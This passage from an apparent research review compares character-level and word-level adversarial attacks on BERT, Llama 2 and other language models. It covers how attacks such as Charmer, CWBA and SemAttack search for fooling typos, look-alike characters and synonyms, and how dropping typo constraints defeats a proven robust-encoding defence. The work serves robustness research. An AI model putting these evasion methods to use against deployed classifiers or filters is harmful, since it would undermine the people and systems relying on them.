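Word-level attacks vary just as widely. On AG News, BAE fooled BERT 17% of the time, BERT-Attack 30%, and TextGrad, a gradient-based attack on word pieces, 86%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares three word-level attacks on another BERT classifier, which was 76.8% accurate on unaltered texts. A2T lowered its accuracy to 44.3%, BAE to 27.6%, and a new genetic search to 5.8%. The genetic search changed 20.7% of the words, compared with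 12.0% for A2T, and used six to eight times as many queries. Because attacks at the same level differ this much, a comparison of one attack from each level is weak evidence about the levels themselves.

Charmer's advantage also depends on whether one measures time or queries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which can score hundreds of altered sentences at once. For an attacker using someone else's service, the number of queries may matter more. SST-2 sentences have 214 slots on average and an alphabet of 55 symbols, so a round of Charmer takes about $214 + 20 \times 56 = 1{,}334$ queries. At about one and a half edits per success, Charmer needs roughly 2,000 queries per sentence. Charmer-Fast would need roughly 470, and it also succeeded on every SST-2 sentence. TextFooler needed about 120 in the experiments by Formento and colleagues on MR, whose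 sentences are of similar length. The character-level attack is therefore more successful but takes more queries than TextFooler, about four times as many for the fast version and well over ten times as many for the full one.

An attacker who can't query the victim model gains little from either method. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues took texts made to fool one model and tried them on another, they found no clear difference between Charmer and TextFooler. The highest success rate was 55%, for Charmer on MNLI, and on AG News no combination of attack and models exceeded 10%.

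### The same attacks against Llama 2

The comparison also covers Llama 2-Chat 7B, a fairly small large language model from 2023. It received a question such as "Is the given review positive or negative?" with each text, and the attacks used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Because each query is slow, the researchers ran only Charmer-Fast. They also shortened its search by first hiding each word piece in turn and looking for slots only in the ten pieces that mattered most. These are the success rates:

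| Attack | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 50.8% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| TextBugger | 41.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 57.9% | 60.3% | 90.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.8% | 64.0% | 86.4% |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.5% | 93.5% | 97.1% |

RTE, like SNLI, asks whether one text follows from another. The order is much the same as for BERT, with Charmer-Fast ahead of TextFooler and TextFooler ahead of both older character-level attacks. Charmer-Fast changed an average of 1.7 to 2.6 characters per text.

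Abad Rocamora and colleagues report similar results for Vicuna 7B, but two rows of the Vicuna table are identical to rows in the Llama 2 table. TextFooler's Vicuna results on SST-2 match its Llama 2 results on QNLI, and DeepWordBug's RTE results are the same for both models. This looks like a copying error. The Vicuna results on QNLI aren't duplicated, and they show Charmer-Fast succeeding 98.4% of the time and TextFooler 51.3%.

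### Whether Charmer's texts are valid

Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports a human evaluation of Charmer's texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a text within a few edits of the original will usually keep its meaning, and they support this with edit distances and similarity scores. But edit distance favours typos by construction, and Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores of this kind barely distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

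The appendix shows how automatic measures can mislead. It reports perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. By this measure, reversing the review is a much smaller change than misspelling it. The researchers therefore warn against using perplexity to judge whether people would notice an attack.

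They also print fifteen of Charmer's texts. Most of the edits are harmless, such as "for$ce" for "force" and "p4art" for "part". But in a sentence about articles that "are not able to be searched", Charmer changes "not" to "Got", which removes the negation that the label depends on. It also changes "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really Yikes the newest benefits", which some readers might take as a complaint. One news item needed more than a dozen edits and is hard to read.

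The word-level attacks ran under their loose default rules, so TextFooler's success rates also include invalid texts. If 92% of its texts kept their label, as in Jin and colleagues' evaluation on MR, its rate of label-preserving success on SST-2 would be about $0.952 \times 0.92$, or 88%. Charmer's rate would fall below that only if human readers gave more than 12% of its texts a different label. That seems unlikely for typos of one or two characters, but it is possible without a rule against edits that form real words.

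Typos also work poorly when the text must not look altered. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, annotators compared long scientific papers with altered versions and often failed to identify DeepWordBug's changes. But once they knew the text had been attacked and read it carefully, they located the misspellings with 96% accuracy, and were less accurate with TextFooler's synonyms.

### Punctuation where synonyms are few

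If strict word-level attacks fail because they have too few options, then reducing the number of synonyms should give character-level attacks the advantage. Formento and colleagues tested this with a variant of DeepWordBug that inserts punctuation marks inside words. It ranks words by importance as TextFooler does, then tries the permitted marks at every position in each important word and keeps the most damaging result. In one example, changing "without" to "withou't" in "the movie is without intent" changes the model's label from negative to positive.

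The researchers tested both attacks against BERT on MR, giving TextFooler between one and ten synonyms per word and the punctuation attack between one and ten kinds of mark. Punctuation succeeded more often when there were few options, and TextFooler did when there were many. The comparison slightly favors punctuation, because a single kind of mark can go in several places in a word, while a single synonym is only one option. But punctuation also did better at low numbers of queries, and the researchers found the same pattern on MNLI. The shortage of synonyms may be a practical problem in fields such as law and biology, where general-purpose word vectors cover the vocabulary poorly.

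The attack also lowered accuracy more when it searched for the best position. When the attack tried an apostrophe at every position in a word, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 19.6%. When it put the apostrophe at a random position, accuracy fell only to 39.0%.

With more options available, these were the results against the same BERT model:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Queries |
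|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 43.2% | 48% | 36 |
| Punctuation | 17.4% | 79% | 75 |
| TextFooler | 9.4% | 89% | 119 |
| TextFooler with punctuation | 7.6% | 91% | 105 |
| Sememes with particle swarm | 7.0% | 92% | 4,951 |

DeepWordBug's 48% success rate in the tests by Formento and colleagues is far below its 81% on SST-2 in the tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. The texts differ, and Formento and colleagues also rejected any altered text whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. DeepWordBug's average similarity on SST-2 was about 0.80, so this rule would probably exclude many of its altered texts.

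The combined attack, which chose between punctuation and synonyms at each word, succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler and used fewer queries. It also needed only 20 synonyms per word, compared with TextFooler's 50. An attacker can combine the two levels, using a typo where a word has no good synonym. Adding punctuation to the swarm attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 6.0% and cut the queries to 988, but the researchers also made the swarm much smaller, which would save most of those queries by itself.

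The punctuation attack scored exactly 1 for similarity, which suggests that the encoder ignores the inserted marks and so can't measure their effect. The human evidence is more useful, but it comes from only two reviewers. They gave the original label to 98% of 100 altered texts, but disagreed so much about the grammar of those texts that their grammar ratings mean little.

Two other people read words aloud, some of them very heavily altered. They read 87 words a minute without alterations, 63 with apostrophes inserted, and only 7 with random letters inserted. So two attacks with the same edit distance can differ greatly in how readable they leave the text. Charmer has no rule favouring more readable edits, but it tends to make them because its most common edits insert punctuation marks and symbols such as percentage signs.

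### Newer language models

More recent comparisons often find that word-level changes do more damage. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) used both kinds of attack on the same modern language models, and the character-level DeepWordBug generally lowered accuracy less than the word-level BAE. The paper's explanation is that these models cope well with misspellings, while a new word can change what a question means.

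However, in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to only 55% of the texts BAE had altered, so some of BAE's apparent damage to modern models could come from edits that changed the right answer.

Still, the results for these two attacks suggest that random typos lose their effect as models improve. In the tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, DeepWordBug succeeded more often than BAE on all five datasets against BERT, but BAE succeeded more often on two of the three datasets against Llama 2. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) likewise finds that current models can tolerate very heavy character-level noise.

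Tolerating random noise is a much weaker property than withstanding a search for edits that fool the model. Llama 2 resisted DeepWordBug about half the time, but Charmer-Fast fooled it on more than 90% of texts with fewer edits. The results for random noise are also mixed. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), a model without special training was less robust to character noise (0.30) than to word noise (0.17), on a scale where lower means more robust.

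Results are also mixed for models that write code. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) concludes that word-level changes do the most harm, because they can alter the meaning of the code. In one pair of its tests, however, character-level typos hurt one of three models more than a word-level change did. The typos reduced the share of problems solved by 12%, 13% and 6%, relative to each model's original performance, and the word-level change reduced it by 7%, 17% and 18%.

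The choice of attacks in recent work depends partly on the available software. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all from 2019 or earlier, and explains that the TextAttack toolkit has limited support for newer methods. A model that does well in such tests may have been tested only on the typos that DeepWordBug or TextBugger generated.

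## How the model's way of reading text affects each attack

The gap in difficulty between word-level and character-level attacks varies with the model under attack, which we wouldn't expect if word-level attacks were harder because of how language works. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran the same search against two English classifiers, and typos did better than synonyms on one and worse on the other. Much of the difference between models seems to come from how each one splits text into units and from the kind of text it was trained on.

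### One typo and one synonym in four designs

Take the review "The recut film is now good." once more. One attacker misspells "good" as "goox", and another replaces "film" with "movie". Before a neural network can process either version, it has to divide the text into units and turn each unit into a vector. Four designs do this differently:

| Design | Input for "goox" | Input for "movie" |
|---|---|---|
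| Character model | four letters, combined into a new word vector | five letters, combined into the vector for "movie" |
| Word model | the symbol for an unknown word | the vector for "movie" |
| Subword model | two or more pieces, perhaps "go" and "ox" | usually one familiar piece |
| Byte-level model | four bytes, one of them wrong | five bytes |

The word model is the easiest to analyse. It has one vector for each word in its vocabulary and a single shared vector for everything else, so "goox", "gxod" and "goood" all produce the same input. Such a typo can only hide the word. An attacker who avoids real words can therefore give the model at most $2^6 = 64$ different inputs, since each of the six words is either hidden or left alone. Hiding "good" may still be enough to change the prediction, because it is the only word that makes this review positive, though hiding one word of a long review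 would usually have much less effect.

A subword tokenizer keeps common words whole and builds all others from smaller pieces. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is a single piece, and "bosfon", which becomes "bo", "sf" and "on". The typo replaces a piece that is common in the model's training data with three that mostly appear there inside other words.

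A byte-level model reads the codes with which a computer stores text. Each English letter takes one byte, so "goox" changes only one of the review's 27 units and doesn't break the word into rare pieces. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list byte-aware designs among the most promising protections against typos, but they don't test one. There is some reason to doubt these designs, because HotFlip easily fooled a model that also read text letter by letter, with only a few changed letters.

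The synonym causes less trouble of this kind. "Movie" is a common word, so in all four designs its units appear in the same order many times in the training data. Whether the prediction changes depends on what the model has learned about "movie" and "film". A rare synonym can cause the same trouble as a typo, because it may be missing from a word model's vocabulary and a tokenizer may split it into pieces.

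### How far one letter can move a word

Character models have no unknown words, which might seem to suit them to misspelt text. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a drawback. They took the vectors that their network built for some misspelt words and looked up the real words with the most similar vectors:

| Edit | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
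| talk → taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| lowered → owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The last of these is fairly harmless, but in the others the network has in effect swapped one word for an unrelated one. A character-level attack can therefore change the meaning for the model, as a bad word-level attack does for the reader, while the reader still sees "local" with a typo. An unknown-word symbol also loses the meaning, but it doesn't point to a particular wrong word. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weakness to a character model having to find a vector for every possible string, which makes the space of vectors more crowded.

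The examples are limited to edits for which the original word was not among the edited word's five nearest neighbours, so we can't tell from them how often changing one letter moves a word this far.

Belinkov and Bisk had reported a similar weakness in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018). According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, character-level translation systems proved overly sensitive to random changes such as keyboard typos. That experiment altered every word in a sentence, while HotFlip changes only a few letters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found HotFlip much more successful than an attack that tries random letters and queries the model.

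### Typos as swaps of word pieces

HotFlip needs a gradient for each letter, and BERT has gradients only for word pieces. Liu and colleagues get round this by treating a typo as the replacement of one piece with another. Their white-box attack, CWBA, has three steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of the model's gradient at each one, and choose those at the top.
2. Divide each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if the tokenizer would keep it whole. The outer pieces are the longest available in the first and second halves of the word.
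3. Keep the outer pieces and replace what lies between them. If the pieces are "da", "ll" and "as", for example, the attack can replace "ll" with "11" and produce "da11as".

To find the replacement, the attack treats the middle piece as a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Letters can't change gradually but weights can, so the gradient can guide them. The attack adjusts the weights to minimise

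$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{vis}}\,\ell_{\text{vis}} + \lambda_{\text{len}}\,\ell_{\text{len}}.$$

The term $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ falls to zero once a wrong label beats the correct one by a set margin. $\ell_{\text{vis}}$ measures how different the new piece looks from the old one, using an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the two in Helvetica. $\ell_{\text{len}}$ penalises a change of length, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. The attack then draws actual pieces from the mixture and tests the result on the model.

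Step 2 keeps the outer pieces of the word long so that they are less likely to merge with the new letters when the model's tokenizer divides the finished misspelling again. If the boundaries fall in different places, the model receives a different input from the one the attack optimised.

Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and smaller edit distances than earlier attacks, and their human evaluation supports the claim that the altered texts keep their labels. In a subword model, typos and synonyms both change the input pieces, so an attacker can use much the same gradient search to look for either. The two searches differ in which replacements the constraints allow.

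### The same search on BERT and an LSTM

SemAttack, the method of Wang and colleagues, is a white-box attack that can use several candidate sets. It adjusts the vectors of the text until the model moves towards a wrong label, and replaces each word with the permitted candidate closest to its adjusted vector. A penalty on the size of the adjustment keeps most words unchanged. The permitted candidates can be typos of the kind that TextBugger makes, synonyms from WordNet, or words that have similar BERT vectors in similar contexts. These are the success rates for typos and WordNet synonyms:

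| Texts | Victim model | Typos | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | BERT | 42.4% | 84.6% |
| Yelp, five star ratings | LSTM | 67.2% | 47.9% |
| SNLI | BERT | 21.2% | 53.8% |
| SNLI | LSTM | 53.8% | 40.7% |

Synonyms work better than typos against BERT, but the reverse is true for the LSTM on both datasets. The LSTM probably takes whole words as input, in which case most typos would turn a word into one outside its vocabulary. BERT splits words into pieces, and the pieces a typo leaves intact may still partly indicate what the word was.

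The comparison is uneven because, on Yelp, the typo attack changed 14.7% of the words when attacking the LSTM and only 4.7% when attacking BERT. Some of its extra success against the LSTM may therefore come from the extra edits. Charmer's results also showed that typos can do better than 42.4% against BERT.

Wang and colleagues also tested DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, on texts they had altered to fool BERT on SNLI. The typos fooled its largest version 90.5% of the time and the WordNet synonyms 86.8%. Typos had fooled BERT itself on only about a fifth of the texts, so the transfer test presumably used only the successful ones. Even so, a typo that fools one subword model seems to have a good chance of fooling another. The larger DeBERTa was no more robust than the smaller one.

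### Chinese, where a character can be a word

Character-level search takes much more computation in Chinese than in English. Common written Chinese uses thousands of characters, which Wang and colleagues say increases the number of candidates by two orders of magnitude. By the earlier formula, a 100-character text has at most $9{,}001 \times 201$ single edits, or about 1.8 million, with a set of 9,000 Chinese characters, compared with 12,261 with a set of 60 English symbols.

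Most of these edits would be useless to an attacker, because replacing a Chinese character with an arbitrary one often changes the meaning. SemAttack allows only characters that look like the original or have the same pronunciation, and it allows fewer than six same-sounding replacements for each character. In one example, it replaced the first character of *shenme* ("what") with one that readers would take for a common typo. The model then classified an education news item as entertainment.

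Against a Chinese version of BERT, these substitutions did far better than synonyms from WordNet:

| Texts | Similar characters | WordNet synonyms | Words with similar BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUNews, news in 14 classes | 96.6% | 15.6% | 95.0% |
| WeChat finance texts, 11 classes | 86.0% | 32.8% | 96.8% |

Word-level attacks in Chinese may not be as hard as the first two columns suggest. In the third column, where candidates came from BERT, replacements chosen for their meaning did about as well as similar characters on THUNews and better on the finance texts. SemAttack replaces one token at a time, and Chinese BERT's tokens are mostly single characters. WordNet probably did poorly because a database of word synonyms has few entries for those.

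Many characters are words in their own right, so the distinction between character-level and word-level attacks is also less clear than in English. If an attack replaces a character with one that sounds the same, a reader may see a typo while the model receives a different word.

People labeled altered THUNews items about as accurately (93.7%) as unaltered ones (94.0%). But they only had to choose between the correct label and the one the attacker wanted, and the altered texts combined all three kinds of candidate. So the result can't show whether similar characters preserve the label better than synonyms do.

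### Arabic, where five related models disagree

If the units of reading decided the matter, models that all use word pieces should have the same weaknesses. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five models of the BERT type on tweets labelled as positive or negative. Three of their attacks worked on characters, by inserting vowel marks, exchanging letters that look alike, or respelling words to suggest another dialect. Two worked on words. One replaced them with words that AraBERT proposed, and the other exchanged conjunctions for similar ones. These are the models' accuracies before and after each attack:

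| Model | Unaltered | Vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Dialect spellings | Proposed words | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% | 81% | 36% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 60% | 97.5% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% | 47.8% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 50% | 55% |

Vowel marks and look-alike letters severely damage AraBERT's performance, while the proposed words have fairly little effect, perhaps partly because AraBERT itself generated them. MARBERT has the opposite weakness. The difference probably comes from the training text. AraBERT was trained mainly on standard written Arabic, while MARBERT was trained on tweets in many dialects, some of them mixed with other scripts. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that this exposure to messy text made MARBERT more robust to altered letters.

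Alajmi and colleagues say the character edits ignored which parts of the text matter, while the word edits started with the most influential words. But an accuracy of 2% on a two-way choice is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Noise that only hid the meaning would not push accuracy below chance like this, so the character attack may have kept altering each text until the model failed. They say elsewhere that they tailored the character-level examples to each model, which is consistent with that.

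Arabic writers usually leave out vowel marks. An attack that adds the wrong ones may also be invalid, because they can turn a word into a different word with the same letters. Alajmi and colleagues checked similarity with automatic measures, which don't show whether a reader would ignore a wrong vowel mark or be misled by it.

### Random typos in current language models

Zhu and colleagues measured how random typos affect language models that answer questions and solve problems. In each prompt, they altered one letter in 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The four tasks were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), practical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). These are the average accuracies:

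| Model | No typos | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

With typos in 30% of the words, the four small open models fell to about the level of guessing on PIQA. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on them, so longer prompts alone don't explain the losses.

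The largest losses were mostly in mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K when letters were swapped, but some of the swapped characters were digits. If a typo changes 48 clips to 84, the correct answer changes too, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. By the usual definition, that is not a valid adversarial example. In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean problem, Zhu and colleagues found that it failed 77% of the time when a typo changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. They present the altered numbers as evidence of fragility, since no one can recover the original from the altered text. It seems more accurate to say that those typos changed the question, so the 33% failure rate for other typos is better evidence of a real weakness.

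On GSM8K, but not on the other tasks, swapped letters harmed every model in the table more than keyboard errors did. Altered numbers may also explain this difference, if the keyboard errors changed fewer digits.

Turning on reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typos. With reasoning on, it lost 59 of its correct answers to keyboard errors across 400 questions, compared with 37 with reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a long chain of reasoning amplifies the damage. However, each task had only 100 questions, and on PIQA the model lost fewer answers with reasoning on. Without reasoning, its HellaSwag score rose three points when letters were swapped, presumably by chance. The evidence is stronger that reasoning fails to repair typos than that it makes their effects worse.

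### Whether broken words explain the losses

Zhu and colleagues trace the losses to the tokenizer. A typo breaks a word into unusual pieces, which receive too much of the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each piece influences the processing of the others. In one math problem, keyboard errors increased the number of pieces from 48 to 63, and the altered pieces received 67% of the attention. The model copied the number 4 from the problem as its answer, but the correct answer was 14.

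Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the attention pattern from the clean text so that it would ignore the broken pieces of misspelt words, but left those pieces in place. The model did even worse on GSM8K. Restoring the correct pieces as well recovered 71% of the lost accuracy. Apparently the model had been using the broken pieces to identify the original words.

Other experiments in the same paper fit the explanation less well. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% with clean prompts, 66.2% with harmless extra words, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. The swapped letters broke up words just as much as the keyboard errors did but did less harm than the extra words. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, text-scanning errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet accuracy on GSM8K was 91% with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps. Zhu and colleagues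 say that scanning errors produce more familiar pieces. Another possibility is that the swaps altered more numbers.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In three experiments on different samples of GSM8K problems, keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 5, 18 and 38 percentage points.

The same tests on Llama-3.3-70B also replaced words with others that sound the same, which is close to a word-level change. This left every word whole, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 95% to 93%. A wrong but familiar word apparently did little harm when it was chosen at random and the rest of the problem made the meaning clear. Zhu and colleagues did not test near-synonyms, so the experiment doesn't show whether word-level or character-level changes are more harmful.

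They also tested Chinese mathematics problems, replacing characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 94% to 64%. They treat these replacements as equivalent to keyboard errors, but most people type Chinese by sound, so a real error would more often be a wrong character with the right pronunciation. Readers might also have more trouble with the Unicode replacements than with an English typo.

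Other studies find less uniform effects. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate left Qwen's performance nearly unchanged on XNLI, a multilingual task like SNLI. Its accuracy on mathematics problems in several languages fell from about 40% to about 27%, but only at a typo rate of 70%. *LANTERN* (2026) found that robustness depends on the model and the dataset. In one of its noise tests, Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a set of reasoning problems, while two other models, including one with only a billion parameters, improved slightly.

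All of these experiments place typos at random, whereas an attacker would choose where to put them. Zhu and colleagues tested how much placement matters by adding an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems. Swapping letters in that sentence lowered four models' scores by an average of 2.5 points, while swapping letters in the part needed for the answer lowered them by 21 points. Tests with random typos can therefore underestimate how much a search like Charmer-Fast would reduce accuracy.

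### Code models and the choice of attacks

The claim that word-level changes harm current models more than character-level changes rests partly on experiments with code. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* altered the plain-English descriptions of programming tasks. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the share of problems Llama-3-8B solved fell by a median of 24.06% with word-level changes and 4.61% with character-level changes.

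The medians compare different mixtures of attacks. Three of the six word-level methods came from a toolkit of adversarial attacks, and the rest made simple changes without a search. Only one of the five character-level methods was an adversarial attack. Separating the two groups removes most of the difference:

| Type of change | Word level | Character level |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 40.27% to 45.39% | 44.03% |
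| Simple changes | 0.68% to 7.85% | 1.02% to 4.78% |

Whether a change came from an adversarial attack mattered far more than whether it altered words or characters. However, the attacks probably did not search for texts that fooled Llama itself, because an attack optimised against the model should do at least as much damage as random changes. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, the attacks reduced Llama's performance by at most 3.16%, while random synonyms and random changes of capitals each reduced it by 16.84%.

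The adversarial attacks also altered the descriptions more aggressively than the simple changes did. When the researchers read a sample, they found that the simple changes generally kept the meaning, while the toolkit's attacks sometimes damaged it. DeepWordBug had replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same, so a person would not notice the change, but the model receives a different character.

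The ranking on MBPP is reversed for CodeGen-2B-mono, another model in the same study, with a median loss of 0.32% for word-level changes and 33.66% for character-level ones. But two of the word-level attacks changed the outcome on none of the 974 problems, although they greatly reduced the performance of most other models. The altered descriptions may never have reached the model, so this ranking is no more reliable than the one for Llama.

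## What defences and proofs show about robustness at each level

A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget and one set of permitted changes, found no text that fooled the model. HotFlip's failures at word level, for example, were little evidence of the network's robustness, since TextFooler later fooled the same type of network on nearly all similar sentences. The same problem affects defences, because researchers usually judge a defence by how many attacks fail against it.

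Such tests have led many researchers to regard character-level attacks as easier to stop. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, write that a spell check in front of the model easily defends against character-level attacks, but that word-level attacks are harder to defend against. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, make a similar point more cautiously. A spelling corrector can't catch synonym substitutions, because a synonym such as "movie" is spelled correctly. Whether it stops typos depends on which typos the attacker may make.

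### Correcting typos before the model reads them

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, without their order, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are the same input. It also uses the surrounding words, and it learns from randomly misspelt reviews to output the correct word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

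When the recogniser can't identify a word, the system can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace the word with a neutral one such as "a".

The attacker in these tests could insert or delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Only the inner letters of a word could change, and stop-words and words of fewer than four letters were off limits. With one edit allowed, the attack tried every possibility, so the resulting accuracy is the exact robust accuracy for that set of changes. With two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, which gives an upper bound. These are the accuracies for BERT on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

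| Defence | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on typos that fool the model | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with larger-vocabulary backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

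The neutral-word version is the more robust of the two recognisers, even though it gets 10.6% of words wrong compared with 6.9% for the other. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different inputs an attacker can make the classifier receive. A correction that is always wrong in the same way helps an attacker less than one that is usually right but varies. For every hundred typos tried in a word, the neutral-word version produces about 11 different inputs for BERT, while using the larger vocabulary produces about 15 and passing unknown words through produces about 30.

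Sensitivity also helps explain why, without defences, a network that reads characters lost more accuracy than a similar one that reads whole words. One edit cut the character network's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6% and the word network's from 79.2% to 58.6%. Most typos in a word give the word network the same input, but each gives the character network a different one.

In a small check, people still saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the model, and in 49 of 50 unaltered ones, so most of these attacks were valid. Even with the best defence, the classifier was wrong on a quarter of the sentences when the attacker could change a single letter.

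### Giving confusable words the same code

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) sort the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and replace each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. This avoids having to guess which word the writer meant. Suppose "good" and "gold" share a cluster. Changing "good" to "gold" in "The recut film is now good" then has no effect, because BERT receives "good" either way. The drawback is that BERT also receives a review of a gold ring as a review of a good ring.

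A misspelling that isn't in the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it. "Aut", for example, could come from "at" or "aunt", so it gets the code for "at". If "aunt" is in a different cluster, misspelling it as "aut" changes the classifier's input.

The clusters have to balance two aims. Stability means that a word's typos lead to few different codes:

$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|.$$

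Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of word $w_i$, and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number of codes that its permitted typos can produce. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, and it falls most when two frequent words share a code. Putting every word in a single cluster would make the encoding perfectly stable but the classifier useless. Jones and colleagues start with each word in its own cluster and keep merging clusters while that improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity.

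Their attacker may make one typo in every word of the sentence at once, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million permitted versions, and the average for SST-2 sentences is $10^{97}$. But for 66% of SST-2 sentences, all the versions lead to the same sequence of codes, and most of the rest lead to only a few. The researchers can run BERT on each sequence and so compute the exact robust accuracy:

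| System | SST-2, unaltered | SST-2, typos | Six tasks, unaltered | Six tasks, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | at most 8.7% | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with typo corrector | 89.6% | at most 53.2% | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first two rows give upper bounds on accuracy because they come from a beam search, which may have missed some texts that fool the model. Against the robust encodings, the same search reduced average accuracy to 73.4%, about two points above the exact figure. Nobody knows how large this gap is for the other systems.

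Getting this guarantee lowers BERT's accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences by more than ten points. But if the attacker makes only the changes the guarantee covers, the defended model is far more accurate than the undefended one, and no search method can lower its accuracy on these test sentences below 80.7%.

### The same defences under different rules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues retested both defences on SST-2 with Charmer, their character-level attack. They list five rules that the earlier tests had imposed:

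- Do not edit the same word twice.
- Do not change a word's first character.
- Do not change its last character.
- Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
- Use only lowercase English letters.

They then ran the attack with all five rules, with each one dropped in turn, and with none. These are the attack success rates:

| Rules | Typo corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
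| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last character may change | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character may change | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The proof by Jones and colleagues was correct, but it covered only a particular set of typos. Within that set, the attack almost never worked. Allowing edits to short words made no difference to the robust encodings because their guarantee already covered such words. Outside the set, the defence gave hardly any protection.

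Much of this is probably due to how the encodings treat unfamiliar strings. A string that isn't a permitted typo of any known word becomes a single unknown-word symbol, which BERT receives as a blank. An edit that isn't a permitted typo can therefore hide an important word from BERT.

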